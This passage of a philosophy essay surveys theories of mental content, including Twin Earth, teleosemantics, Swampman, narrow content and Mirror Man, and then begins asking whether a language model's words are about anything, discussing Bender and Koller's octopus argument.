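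However, the same reasoning can give the wrong result for cows. If all cows turned bright pink, they might stop making the farmer think "cow", while a horse on a dark night still would, because it would look the way cows used to. Fodor has to exclude this case, and it is hard to see how he can without assuming that the thought is about cows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor explained how his theory avoids the disjunction problem one way in 1987 and another way in 1990. Manfredi and Summerfield argue in *Robustness without asymmetry* (1992) that he failed to give conditions that are both naturalistic and sufficient for a state to have a content.

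### What a state is for

Fred Dretske, who had also tried to explain content by causes, turned to biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. *Teleosemantics* tries to explain mistakes in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and those functions are usually what the systems were selected for.

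For Dretske, the frog's state is about whatever it has the function of indicating. But in the frog's pond, the state indicated both flies and small dark moving things. Selection may have favoured the frog's eyes for locating flies, or for locating small dark moving things, which were usually flies. Past frogs got the same meals either way, so it isn't clear that natural selection determines which of the two the state is about.

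Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that *use* the state. Snapping helped past frogs only when they caught something nourishing, so she takes the state to be about frog food, even though nothing in the frog's eye or brain responds to nourishment as such. On her view, a laboratory frog that snaps at pellets all day is wrong every time, although its eyes are working perfectly.

Karen Neander looks at the systems that *produce* the state. Her 2017 theory, as Collier summarises it in *Seeing Past Causes*, is that such a state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. A fly affects the frog's eye by being small, dark and moving, so the state is about something small, dark and moving. The frog is then not mistaken about the pellet, and Neander has to look for mistakes elsewhere, for example in frogs with damaged eyes. Collier contrasts this with theories on which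 the state has the function of varying along with F, and says the two can ascribe different contents. They can differ because one thing can vary along with another that doesn't cause it, as a barometer reading does with tomorrow's storm. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, points out that Neander's theory covers only low-level, non-conceptual cognition. It is therefore not meant to explain why Oscar's beliefs are about water.

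Papineau's theory of belief begins with desires. A desire is for whatever result past selection favoured it for producing. Selection includes learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food, so desires need not be innate. A belief is true when the actions it leads to would satisfy the person's desires. Because Papineau settles what desires are for before defining true belief, he avoids the circle in Stalnaker's definitions, which let us swap tea and coffee throughout Emil's wants and beliefs. He can also say that the man driving to see his mother doesn't want to use petrol, since his desire wasn't selected for making him use petrol. His theory suggests that the frog's state is about food, as long as the frog has something like a desire for food.

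A standard objection is that some beliefs are useful because they are false. Perhaps people tend to believe before a fight that they won't get hurt, because those who believed it were less likely to flinch. The belief serves its biological purpose even when they do get hurt. Papineau replies that this special purpose is separate from the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to help people get what they want. His character Cuthbert Coward wants above all to avoid a scratch. If someone persuades him that he won't be hurt, he may join the battle, but he will get what he wants only if the belief is true.

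This is a good answer if we already know what Cuthbert wants, but the frog's problem can arise for desires too. An appetite for sweet fruit brought our ancestors fruit, sugar, energy and eventually children, and selection favoured the appetite because it led to all of these. We need some further reason to say that the appetite is for fruit rather than energy.

Philosophers disagree about how serious these problems are. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this kind of indeterminacy is a main reason people think the whole project may be doomed. A blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, recounts three philosophers saying in conversation that everyone at Rutgers accepts that psychosemantics failed. The blogger thought the theories had made real progress.

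The frog may be a misleading test case. As with Fido and his bone, several descriptions may fit its state equally well, and perhaps no fact about the frog decides between them. By contrast, a woman who finds a fly in her soup can believe that it is a fly, deny that it is food, and think separately about its colour. A theory could reasonably leave the frog's content unsettled, but it would have to explain what settles the content of the woman's thoughts, and it isn't obvious that adding detail to a theory designed for frogs would do this.

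### Swampman

Davidson's 1987 *Swampman* example tests any theory that relies on history. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical double. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends by name and appears to go on writing his articles. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and has no thoughts at all, because he never learned what any of his words mean.

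Teleosemantics also implies that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, at least at first, because no selection process produced his states. This is hard to accept, because if he burns his hand on a pan and rushes to the tap, we would naturally say that he wants cold water and believes the tap will supply it. A defender can reply that Swampman's heart has no function either, on the usual definition, although it pumps blood as well as anyone's. But it is easier to believe that his heart has no function than that he doesn't want anything. On the simplest form of Fodor's theory, what a state is about depends only on what does or would cause it, so Swampman can have thoughts from the beginning.

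Even then, the contents of some of Swampman's thoughts may be undetermined. Suppose the lightning had struck in outer space and produced a double of both Oscar and Toscar. When this creature thinks that some water would be nice, his thought doesn't seem to be about H2O rather than XYZ. We could say that he wants something clear and drinkable, and that either liquid would do. So Swampman is a better objection to the claim that *all* content depends on history than to the claim that some of it does.

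### Knowing what you think without looking

If Oscar's thought depends on his surroundings, it may seem that he has to investigate them to find out what he is thinking. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argues that there is a real conflict here. We ordinarily suppose that people can know what they are thinking just by reflecting, which McKinsey calls *a priori* knowledge. Let E be whatever fact about the outside world Oscar's thought requires, such as the existence of water. According to McKinsey, these three claims can't all be true:

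1. Oscar knows a priori that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. His thinking that water is wet necessarily depends on E.
3. Nobody can know E a priori.

Burge accepts all three. He can point out that Oscar could not have existed without his mother, yet Oscar can know by reflection that he exists without knowing by reflection that his mother did. McKinsey replies that this sense of "depends" makes externalism true but trivial, because *every* state of Oscar's, including his headaches, would depend on something outside him: he couldn't have had any of them without his mother. McKinsey thinks externalists must mean that someone could *deduce* E from the fact that Oscar is thinking that water is wet, together with premises that anyone can know by reflection. Oscar could then make the deduction himself and know by reflection alone that water exists.

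Externalists can reject the choice McKinsey offers them. Oscar's thoughts about water and gold both depend on his mother, but perhaps only his thoughts about water depend on water. That would be an interesting claim about content even if nobody could discover it by reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply by Anthony Brueckner, who also points out that Twin Earth doesn't show that water is *necessary* for thoughts about water.

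### A planet with no water

Boghossian tries to rule out this reply. In his version, Oscar reasons that if he has the concept of water, then water exists, and that since he has the concept, water exists. An externalist may say that we know the first premise only because we have discovered that the word "water" names a real substance. So Boghossian asks what externalists should say about people whose word "water" names nothing. On *Dry Earth*, people seem to see a clear, tasteless liquid in their rivers and taps, but it is a mirage.

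Perhaps the Dry Earthians' word "water" expresses a compound idea, such as the idea of a clear, tasteless liquid that flows in rivers. Boghossian finds this natural, but he thinks an externalist can't accept it. The Twin Earth argument assumes that Oscar's idea of water is not such a compound, since a compound would apply to both H2O and XYZ. Dry Earthians use the word just as Oscar does, and Boghossian thinks that whether an idea has parts is an internal matter, which can't depend on what is in the rivers.

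If their word instead expresses a simple idea, there is no fact about what the idea would apply to, since no liquid has ever led anyone on Dry Earth to use the word. Externalists think that an idea must determine what it applies to, so they have to conclude that the word expresses no idea. Boghossian infers that an externalist can work out by reflection that if he has the idea of water, water must have existed.

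Putnam's own account suggests a way out. He says that if the sample someone points to turns out to be the wrong stuff, such as gin, "fallback" conditions apply. Oscar and the Dry Earthians might all use "water" by the same rule, which is to apply it to the kind of liquid in the rivers if there is one, and otherwise to anything clear and tasteless. Their surroundings determine which part of the rule applies. Oscar can then know by reflection that he follows this rule, but he has to investigate to find out which part applies. The problem for externalists is that doubles share this rule, so it looks like the kind of content their argument was supposed to exclude.

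Another reply, in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, is that the Twin Earth argument doesn't show that people need contact with water to have the concept of water. Someone might get the concept from other people, or, as Burge has suggested, a chemist on a waterless planet might arrive at it by theorising about hydrogen and oxygen. Boghossian answers that Oscar knows he isn't a chemist, so he could still work out by reflection that either water exists or other people with the concept do. That would be almost as strange as working out by reflection that water exists.

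Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept that the premises imply the conclusion, but deny that anyone could come to know the conclusion by reasoning from them. Suppose a woman reads ten past four on her watch. She reasons that it is ten past four, that her watch shows ten past four, and that her watch is therefore right. The reasoning is valid, but it gives her no new reason to trust her watch, because she was already relying on it for the time. Perhaps Oscar was likewise relying on the existence of water when he took himself to have a thought about it. But if his self-knowledge rests on an assumption about the outside world, it may not be a priori, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Wright says that people are normally entitled to the assumption without evidence, but then they have some armchair warrant for believing in water, the conclusion he wanted to avoid.

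Others give up the idea that people know their own thoughts purely by reflection. Burge discusses a case in which someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. After some years there, his word "water" will presumably be about XYZ, and he won't have noticed any change. He therefore can't tell by reflection whether his thought is about water or XYZ. Burge denies that this stops him knowing what he thinks. When Oscar judges "I am thinking that water is wet", the judgement includes the thought it describes, and whatever makes the thought about XYZ makes the judgement about XYZ too, so he can't be wrong. This works only for the thoughts he is having at that moment, not for what he believed last year.

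The argument seems to count more against a strong version of self-knowledge than against externalism. Oscar can say what he is thinking, and his surroundings ensure that he says it correctly. It isn't clear why we should also expect him to know, without investigation, how his thought relates to the outside world.

### What fixes a content and what a reporter must accept

Putnam and Burge try to explain what makes Oscar's belief the belief it is. Stroud asks what *we* have to accept to say that Oscar has it. Davidson made claims of both kinds, so they are easy to confuse, but neither kind implies the other.

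Suppose a traveller from Earth had landed on Twin Earth in 1750 and listened to Toscar. She would have taken the liquid in his cup to be water and concluded that he believed water was wet. She would have relied on her own beliefs about the world, as Stroud thinks an interpreter must, and found Toscar right by her own standards. But according to the dependence thesis, she would have been wrong about what he believed, because of a chemical fact that neither of them could have discovered. A philosopher who rejects that thesis and thinks all content comes from within could still accept everything Stroud says about what the traveller had to believe. So the commitment thesis doesn't imply the dependence thesis.

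Ilse's case suggests that the implication doesn't hold in the other direction either, since she correctly reports Ruth's want although she thinks rain is an invention. Burge's arthritis example strengthens this point. Hana learned the word "yellow" from people who believe in colours. On Burge's view, she can mean by it what they mean, even if she now rejects much of what they say about it, and so she can use it to report that Jones believes lemons are yellow. Stroud might say that she has only borrowed her understanding, like the hospital receptionist. But the man with arthritis also depends on others for the meaning of his word, and he seems to have real beliefs about arthritis.

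If nobody could have had the idea of yellow unless something had been yellow, Hana's view of colour would be false, but she could still understand and believe it.

However, "yellow" may not work like "water". Suppose that lemons on Twin Earth reflected light differently from ours but looked exactly the same to everyone. Most people would still call them yellow, just as they call a patch on a television screen yellow, whereas Putnam expects them to stop calling XYZ "water". Value words seem even less like "water". If people on another planet used "wrong" mainly for breaches of honour, and told us that it was not wrong to kill a man over an insult, we would think that they disagreed with us, not that "wrong" was their name for something else.

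## Whether content can be fixed from the inside

Suppose Oscar and Toscar are both thirsty. Each thinks "I'd like some water", walks to the tap and fills a glass. According to the dependence thesis, they want different things, because H2O comes out of one tap and XYZ out of the other. But this difference seems to have no effect on how they move, since their nerves send exactly the same signals to their legs. If people act because of what they want and believe, one might conclude that Oscar and Toscar want and believe the same things, in some sense that doesn't depend on where they live.

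### Why behaviour seems to need an inner cause

Fodor defended an early version of this idea, which he called *methodological solipsism*, in a 1980 paper that John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. A solipsist thinks that nothing exists outside her own mind. Fodor recommended that psychologists explain behaviour as if this were true, though he didn't believe it himself. He took thinking to be a kind of computation, and a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, which is roughly their shape and arrangement. It doesn't respond to what the symbols stand for or whether they are true. His example was a program by Terry Winograd that answered questions in English about some blocks and followed instructions to stack them. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. If the program had any beliefs about blocks, they were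 all false, but this had no effect on how it ran.

Fodor thought something similar was true of people. Suppose Ruth has one rule to take an umbrella if it is raining, and another to take an umbrella if she believes it is raining. The rules sometimes require different things, because she can be wrong about the weather. But she would try to follow both in the same way, by finding out whether it was raining. She can't respond to the rain itself regardless of what she believes about it.

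In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich reaches a similar view by imagining an atom-for-atom replica of a person. Under his *principle of autonomy*, psychologists may explain behaviour only by properties that a person shares with any such replica. The principle excludes knowledge, for example. A student who writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number does so because she believes it. She would have written the same thing if her teacher had only been guessing, although she would not then have known it.

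The principle also causes trouble for belief. Stich believes that he has tasted a certain expensive wine. A replica of him made a moment ago would say the same, but has never tasted any wine. So Stich's belief is true and the replica's is false, and Stich assumes that a true belief and a false one can't be the same belief. If he is right, many beliefs, as we ordinarily distinguish them, are no use for explaining behaviour. We could conclude that a science of behaviour should do without them, or we could look for *narrow content*, which a person and a replica must share.

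Burge rejects the demand for shared properties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains, he accepts that causes work locally but denies that we must classify them by their local properties. An organ that pumps waste might be so like a heart that a surgeon could exchange the two, but it would still be reasonable to classify them separately because they do different jobs in the bodies they normally belong to. Fodor later agreed that some relations to other things affect what something can cause, such as the relation to a star that makes something a planet. But he denied that ordinary content does. Oscar's thoughts lead him to look for water and Toscar's lead him to look for XYZ, but Fodor thought this difference in behaviour followed logically from the difference in their thoughts, and so was not an effect of it.

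Burge seems right that local causes don't settle how psychologists should classify beliefs. Still, Oscar and Toscar both went to the tap, and we would expect a single explanation to cover both. It is harder to say whether that explanation has to mention content. In 1980 Fodor's explanation referred to the form of inner symbols, and we can't tell from a symbol's form what it is about. By 1987 he was defending narrow content, and by 1995 he had decided that psychology didn't need it.

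### A rule from surroundings to contents

Fodor's 1987 proposal, which Stephen White had anticipated, was that Oscar and Toscar share a rule that gives their thoughts different ordinary contents in different surroundings. Let *f* be the narrow content of the thought that each expresses by saying "Water is wet". Then:

*f*(Earth) = that H2O is wet

*f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

What an idea is about depends mainly on the surroundings in which the thinker acquired it, so a sudden move to Twin Earth wouldn't change what Oscar was thinking about.

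The rule itself is neither true nor false. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, Toscar would be right to think "Lake Superior is full of water" and Oscar would be wrong, though they would share a narrow content. We can get something true or false by applying the rule and then checking the result in the same situation. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "That beaker contains water". Three of the possibilities are:

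| Liquid he learned to call "water" | Liquid in the beaker | Ordinary content of his thought | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | The beaker contains H2O | Yes |
| XYZ | XYZ | The beaker contains XYZ | Yes |
| H2O | Sulphuric acid | The beaker contains H2O | No |

Oscar knows no chemistry, so he can't tell which row describes his situation. But he and Toscar each grasp, in effect, that his own thought is true in the first two situations and false in the third.

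Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker ask which situations belong in such a table. The table should include situations in which Oscar has the same thought, but it is unclear what makes it the same. If he only has to have the same inner sentence, we must include situations in which that sentence means that dogs have fur. If the thought must keep its ordinary content, we must leave out Twin Earth. If it must keep its narrow content, we can't draw up the table until we know what the narrow content is.

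Fodor also noticed that nobody can state a narrow content in English, because English words already have ordinary contents. Valerie Walker and Stich suggested using brackets, so that a thought has the narrow content [water is wet] if it is the thought that water is wet, or the corresponding thought in an exact duplicate of someone who thinks that. This gives Oscar the same narrow content as Toscar, but also the same as an expert chemist, who would draw quite different conclusions from it. That is a problem if narrow content is supposed to explain what people infer and do.

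Under the rule, some of what goes on in Oscar's mind can be independent of his surroundings, but the dependence thesis still holds for what his thoughts are about. The rule doesn't support the hope of describing thoughts without mentioning the world, because both sides of each equation refer to it.

### Dividing up the ways things could be

David Chalmers has a version that doesn't start from ordinary contents. He begins with *scenarios*. A scenario is a complete way things might be, for all anyone could tell by reasoning alone, with a marker for who the thinker is and what time it is. Suppose Oscar thinks "There is water in my glass", and consider three scenarios:

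- H2O fills the lakes around him, and there is H2O in his glass.
- XYZ fills the lakes around him, and there is XYZ in his glass.
- XYZ fills the lakes around him, and there is H2O in his glass.

For each scenario, we ask whether Oscar should accept his thought if he finds out that things really are like that. If he learns that the lakes have always been full of XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ. So his thought fits the first two scenarios but not the third, where the glass contains something other than what he has been calling water. Toscar should give the same answers. For Chalmers, the narrow content of the thought is this division between the scenarios it fits and those it doesn't.

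This is consistent with Putnam's claim that XYZ isn't water. Putnam takes for granted that our lakes contain H2O and asks how to describe another place whose lakes contain XYZ. Chalmers asks what we should say if our own lakes turn out to contain XYZ. The two questions can have different answers, just as "If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did" is true, while "If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, someone else would have" is probably false.

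Chalmers's scenarios needn't contain the thought we are asking about. The thought that nobody is thinking fits a scenario with no thinkers, whereas the situations in the beaker table all had to include Oscar's thought. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers says that narrow content, understood this way, has truth conditions of its own. This account also explains why logic alone can't show Pierre his mistake, since everything he believes fits a scenario in which he has heard about a pretty city and lives in a different, ugly one.

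One drawback is that the division gives the same content to any beliefs that reasoning alone could show to be equivalent. Every scenario fits the belief that two plus two is four, as well as the belief in any theorem provable by pure reasoning. So these beliefs all have the same content, although a child can have one without the others. Chalmers suggests that we could draw finer distinctions by requiring less than perfect reasoning.

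The method requires describing scenarios without words like "water", whose meaning depends on the speaker's surroundings. Chalmers allows a full account of the physical world and of everyone's experiences, a statement that nothing else exists, and the words "I" and "now". If the words of physics also turn out to depend on surroundings, he would replace them with a description of how certain basic things cause one another, and cause experiences, according to laws. Critics doubt that there are enough suitable words. Even if there are, many of them describe causes and laws rather than anyone's state of mind. So Chalmers can deny that a thought's narrow content depends on what the world is like, but he still has to describe a world to say what that content is.

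His method also doesn't require us to believe in the worlds we describe. Ilse could think that water never falls from the clouds and still describe a scenario in which it does. This counts against the commitment thesis for rain, but the case of colour is less clear. To say what Jones thinks about a lemon, Hana has to describe scenarios in which lemons are yellow. Perhaps she can do this by mentioning whatever causes a certain kind of experience, but Stroud would ask how she can say which kind without using the word "yellow".

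### Three lamps and three states

Another proposal identifies content with what a state does in a person's thinking. Block laid out a programme for this in 1986. Suppose that ∗ is an inner symbol, and that a woman who believes that it is cold and that it is wet tends to go on to believe "it is cold ∗ it is wet". Suppose too that anyone who tells her "it is cold ∗ it is wet" can get her to believe each of these things. If she treats all her other beliefs in the same way, ∗ surely means "and", and we can work this out without knowing where she grew up.

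It is much less clear that this works for ideas about particular things. Imagine a watchman in front of three lamps that light up in a fixed order: red, green, blue, then red again. He has three inner states, X, Y and Z, each of which is a belief that a certain lamp is on. They work like this:

X leads him to expect Y next.

Y leads him to expect Z next.

Z leads him to expect X next.

Whenever his state changes, he presses the same button. We would like to say that X is about the red lamp, Y about the green one and Z about the blue one. But suppose we say that X is about green, Y about blue and Z about red. Each state still leads to the right expectation, because blue follows green, red follows blue and green follows red. He still presses the button at the same moments. We have changed what every state is about but not what any of them does, so what they do can't settle which lamp X is about.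 Emil's tea and coffee raised a similar difficulty.

Saying that the red lamp causes X would settle the matter, but it brings in the dependence thesis, because someone could rewire the lamps so that a different one caused X. We could instead say that a particular signal from the watchman's eye causes X, which keeps the explanation inside his head. But the three signals are symmetrical too, unless we say what causes them.

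A better reply is that real people's ideas are seldom so symmetrical. Pure yellow looks lighter than pure blue, and people connect red with blood and blue with the sky. The more numerous and varied a person's ideas are, the harder it is to swap their objects without disturbing something, so the watchman is an unusual case. Even so, if a state has a role that no other state in someone's mind has, we can use that role to pick it out, but we still need a reason to say that it is about red.

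Roles also change easily. If Ruth learns that rain will ruin her neighbour's hay, she will draw new conclusions from the belief that it is raining. If every such conclusion is part of the content, she can't learn anything about rain without changing what all her beliefs about rain mean, and she and Piet will hardly ever believe the same thing. Block left open whether a role is a kind of content or only something that helps determine it.

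This proposal comes closer than the others to describing states without mentioning the world. We can call X "the state that comes after Z" without referring to a lamp. But someone who knows only this about X doesn't know what the watchman believes. Relations of this kind may be all there is to know about "and", but "and" isn't something anyone believes or wants.

### Contents that come with experience

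The red lamp looks quite different to the watchman from the green one, and he may think that this is enough to make X a belief about red. Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel, and Angela Mendelovici have defended this kind of view. They hold that some states are about things because of what it is like to be in them. Philosophers call this *phenomenal intentionality*.

Horgan and Tienson argue that some content is narrow, meaning that it depends only on what is going on inside the person. They reason that some content depends only on what a person's experience is like, which in turn depends only on what is going on inside the person.

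To support both premises, they and George Graham describe a brain in a vat. Suppose aliens build an exact copy of your brain and connect it to a computer, which keeps it in the same states as yours for a long time. While you look across a lawn to a hedge, your copy has an experience exactly like yours. It seems to your copy that there is grass nearby and a hedge beyond it. This is false, since there is only a laboratory. The experience could be false only if it had content, yet your copy has never had contact with grass.

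An externalist could reply that the copy's states are about whatever regularly causes them, which is some pattern of activity in the computer. If so, the copy might not be wrong. The reply fits simple causal theories of content, but it seems to leave out how things look to the copy. The lawn looks green and flat and seems to stretch into the distance, and nothing in a computer has to be like that.

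The other premise is also open to doubt. *Phenomenal externalists* think that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that this depends in turn on the thinker's surroundings or history. On this view, your copy might have no experience of a lawn, even though its brain matches yours. This is hard to disprove, but it is also hard to believe that you could lose your present experience just because you had a different past. Philosophers who think that Swampman feels pain when he burns his hand will probably say that the copy has experiences too.

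Perception is the easiest case for the view. Ruth's want for rain and Piet's want for snow are harder, because we supposed the two wants felt the same. Horgan and Tienson think beliefs and desires have a distinctive feel too, so they could reply that we compared only the restlessness, and that wanting rain with rain in mind feels different from wanting snow with snow in mind. This seems right while Ruth is at the window. But she still wants rain later, when she is asleep or thinking only about a game of cards. The boldest defenders, who hold that all other aboutness derives from conscious experience, have to explain how her want gets its object from experiences she is not having.

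### What the girl at the lawn already has

Phenomenal intentionality helps Hana explain how lemons could appear to have a property that nothing has ever had. She can say that an experience is of yellow because of what it is like, whether or not anything is yellow. She still has to explain why an experience like that is of yellow, but your copy in the vat gives her a reason to think that experience could represent a property without depending on things that have it.

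Her allies can also answer Stroud's argument that merely having a perception of green doesn't tell anyone what kind of perception it is. They can say that the lawn looks green, large and flat to the girl, and that its looking that way is part of what her experience is like. They can object that Stroud leaves this out when he assumes that she has a sensation and then has to work out what it is a sensation of. White (2023), in *A Structuralist Theory of Phenomenal Intentionality*, adds that an experience has content only if it presents itself as an experience of something distinct from itself, and that this depends on how its parts are related. So he agrees with Stroud that we don't learn about a world from every sensation, but he looks inside the experience for what makes the difference.

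Stroud could repeat that the girl has no reason to class her perception by the lawn's colour rather than its size. But this concerns how she sorts her perceptions, and the lawn can look green to her even if she doesn't sort them. So both sides may be right. Her experience may represent green from the beginning, and she may still have to learn which similarities matter before she can recognise it as a perception of green. Stroud was mainly interested in how we recognise such perceptions in ourselves and others, so he can accept that her experience has its content before she can recognise it.

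His defenders can add that we described the girl's experience by mentioning grass, size and colour. We could call it "the experience that feels like this", but that would tell nothing to anyone who hadn't had it. It would be like the students calling a belief "Stich's favorite belief". So phenomenal intentionality, too, seems to conflict with the dependence thesis but not with the specification thesis. Its supporters might reply that ordinary words were never meant to capture narrow content. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, point out that many internalists deny that "that" clauses state the narrow contents of our thoughts. These internalists may be right, but then even our best descriptions of our own thoughts fit only roughly, as our descriptions of Fido's thoughts do, and they still mention things such as bones and lawns.

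### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued in *Narrow Content* (2018) that narrow content serves no useful purpose. They begin *Précis of narrow content* (2020) by observing that it is too easy to find some content that duplicates share. If we assigned the same content to every thought anyone has ever had, duplicates would share it, but we would learn nothing about them from it. So Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne require that a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which the thought occurs, determine whether the thought is true.

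They then ask how much the circumstances have to include. Two exact duplicates in identical offices both think "I am in room 250", and only one of them is right. To give both thoughts the same content, we have to say that this content is true or false relative to a thinker. We also have to include the time, because another character, Loop Lady, has an inner life that repeats exactly, and her thought can be true the first time and false the next. Chalmers's scenarios can handle both cases because they mark the thinker and the time.

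Mirror Man is more difficult. The left half of his brain is a perfect mirror image of the right half. A man called Kit is standing to his left, and a wax copy of Kit is to his right. With one half of his brain he thinks "Kit is human" about the man, and with the other half he thinks "Kit is human" about the copy. The two thoughts play matching parts in his mind, so they must have the same narrow content. But one is true and the other is false, and the same person thinks both at the same time.

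We could include the thought itself in the circumstances. That would distinguish the two thoughts, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think it makes things too easy again. If we can mention each thought separately, we can go back to giving every thought the same content and say that some are true and others false because they are different thoughts.

Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man "a formidable stumbling-block" for internalists. Some reply that the two halves don't match exactly, since a left glove isn't quite the same as a right one, or that Mirror Man is two thinkers. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples to which these replies don't apply. Another option is to assign content to the thinker's whole view of the world rather than to single thoughts. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, agrees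 that this is a better way to set up the debate, but thinks it strengthens the case against internalism.

Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that the book doesn't separate thoughts involving words like "I" and "that" from other thoughts, so many of its arguments don't bear on whether content is narrow. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways of interpreting the example and maintains that none of them refutes internalism. Bourget and Mendelovici object that the book tests whether contents can be matched with thoughts in a certain pattern, whereas internalists say that thoughts *represent* their narrow contents. This explains what is wrong with giving every thought the same content. Assigning the content that two plus two is four to a thought about lunch doesn't make the thought represent that content.

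In *Narrow Content*, a review of the book, Chalmers accepts that the argument succeeds against a popular form of narrow content, but denies that it shows content depends on surroundings. He imagines putting Mirror Man in a perfectly symmetrical galaxy, with a real Kit on each side of him. Someone outside the galaxy is observing one Kit, and nobody is observing the other. If Mirror Man thinks "Kit is being observed" about each Kit, one thought is true and the other is false, although the two sides of the galaxy match exactly. It would be silly to conclude that what he means by "Kit" depends on things outside the galaxy. The thoughts differ because there are two Kits, and we can't specify which Kit a thought is about by describing only what things are like.

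Chalmers thinks the same is true of Mirror Man's mind. It contains two experiences, however alike they are, so one thought can be about whatever causes *this* experience and the other about whatever causes *that* one. The two contents then differ, though neither depends on who or what is standing there. Strictly speaking, this gives up narrow content, because your exact duplicate's thoughts would involve the duplicate's experiences, not yours. But it still rejects the dependence thesis, and it explains well enough why duplicates behave alike. Their thoughts follow the same pattern, much as Ruth and Piet may both go to the kitchen because each thinks "I'm hungry".

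Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have a further objection to this. Nobody needs evidence for the thought that Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular. But if each of the two occurrences of the name is about whatever causes it, the thought might be false, because the occurrences might have different causes. Chalmers suggests that both occurrences belong to a single inner word, and that the content involves that word. Mirror Man has two inner words that happen to match.

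Matching items can still differ in this way. For example, four identical balls could sit at the corners of a square, with one rod joining the two on the left and another joining the two on the right. Each ball has the same description, since each is joined to one other, but the top left ball is joined to the bottom left one and not to the top right one. Similarly, two occurrences of a name may or may not be linked, and whether they are can be an entirely internal matter. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think internalists would do better to explain such thoughts by links of this kind than by shared contents, though they have doubts about that too.

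### Content as a gloss

Fodor and his critics assumed that psychologists use content to explain behaviour, and argued about which kind of content they need. Frances Egan thinks a computational theory can explain a capacity without any such content. Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision. According to Marr, an early stage of vision takes in the pattern of light on the retina, blurs it slightly, and marks the places where the brightness changes most sharply. In our world, those places usually correspond to the edges of objects.

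According to Egan, the theory proper describes a mathematical function, which takes one set of numbers for brightness and produces another. When a psychologist adds that the results represent edges, she is giving a *gloss*, which helps us understand how computing this function enables a creature to see. If an exact copy of the mechanism belonged to a creature whose surroundings contained sharp shadows but no sharp edges, we would say that its states represented shadows. Burge takes Marr's theory to show that psychologists classify states by the surroundings in which they normally occur. Egan replies that only the gloss would differ, because the mechanism would still compute the same function.

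This gives Fodor most of what he wanted from methodological solipsism, because the computation depends on what is inside the creature and we don't have to find a narrow content to go with it. It also makes the frog less puzzling. Someone studying how frogs survive may say that the frog's state represents food, while someone studying the frog's eye may say that the same state represents a small dark moving thing. On Egan's view both can be right, as long as each gloss helps explain what that person wants to explain.

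Egan can agree that the content we ascribe varies with a creature's surroundings, but she holds that it also depends on our interests. Her view also keeps most of the specification thesis. We could describe Marr's mechanism using only numbers, but we would have to mention edges or shadows to say what its states are about.

This is harder to accept about Ruth. She wants rain whether or not it suits anyone to describe her that way, and she would be surprised to learn that a psychologist with other interests could correctly say she wanted something else. People also give glosses because of what they want to explain, and if those wants were about something only because somebody else had given a gloss, that person's wants would need a gloss too, and so on. A defender can avoid this by applying the view to the inner workings of vision but not to wants and beliefs, but that leaves unexplained what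 makes Ruth's want a want for rain.

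## What a language model's words and internal states are about

A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, trained to predict the next word in a text. If we give it the words "The capital of France is", it will almost certainly continue with "Paris". Some pattern of activity inside the network produces this answer. The pattern might be a belief about a city, or it might be only about words, a record that "Paris" usually comes next.

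These two descriptions have different truth conditions. Suppose the French government secretly moved the capital to Lyon last night. The belief that Paris is the capital would be false, while the record that "Paris" usually follows those words would still be correct. The model would still answer "Paris", but so would everyone in France who hadn't heard about the move. Its answer therefore doesn't show which description is right.

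### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that systems trained only on text never connect words to what they are about. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it, and intents are usually about things outside language. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that has encountered only the *form* of language, such as marks on a page, can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

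Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

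This argument has held up poorly as a prediction of what models would be able to do. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, though they have learned from far more text than two people could exchange, and many have learned from pictures too. But Bender and Koller also argued that when A takes "Cool idea" as praise for her catapult, she supplies the meaning herself. A reader might be doing the same with a chatbot's advice, however good that advice is.

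### Borrowing names from other speakers

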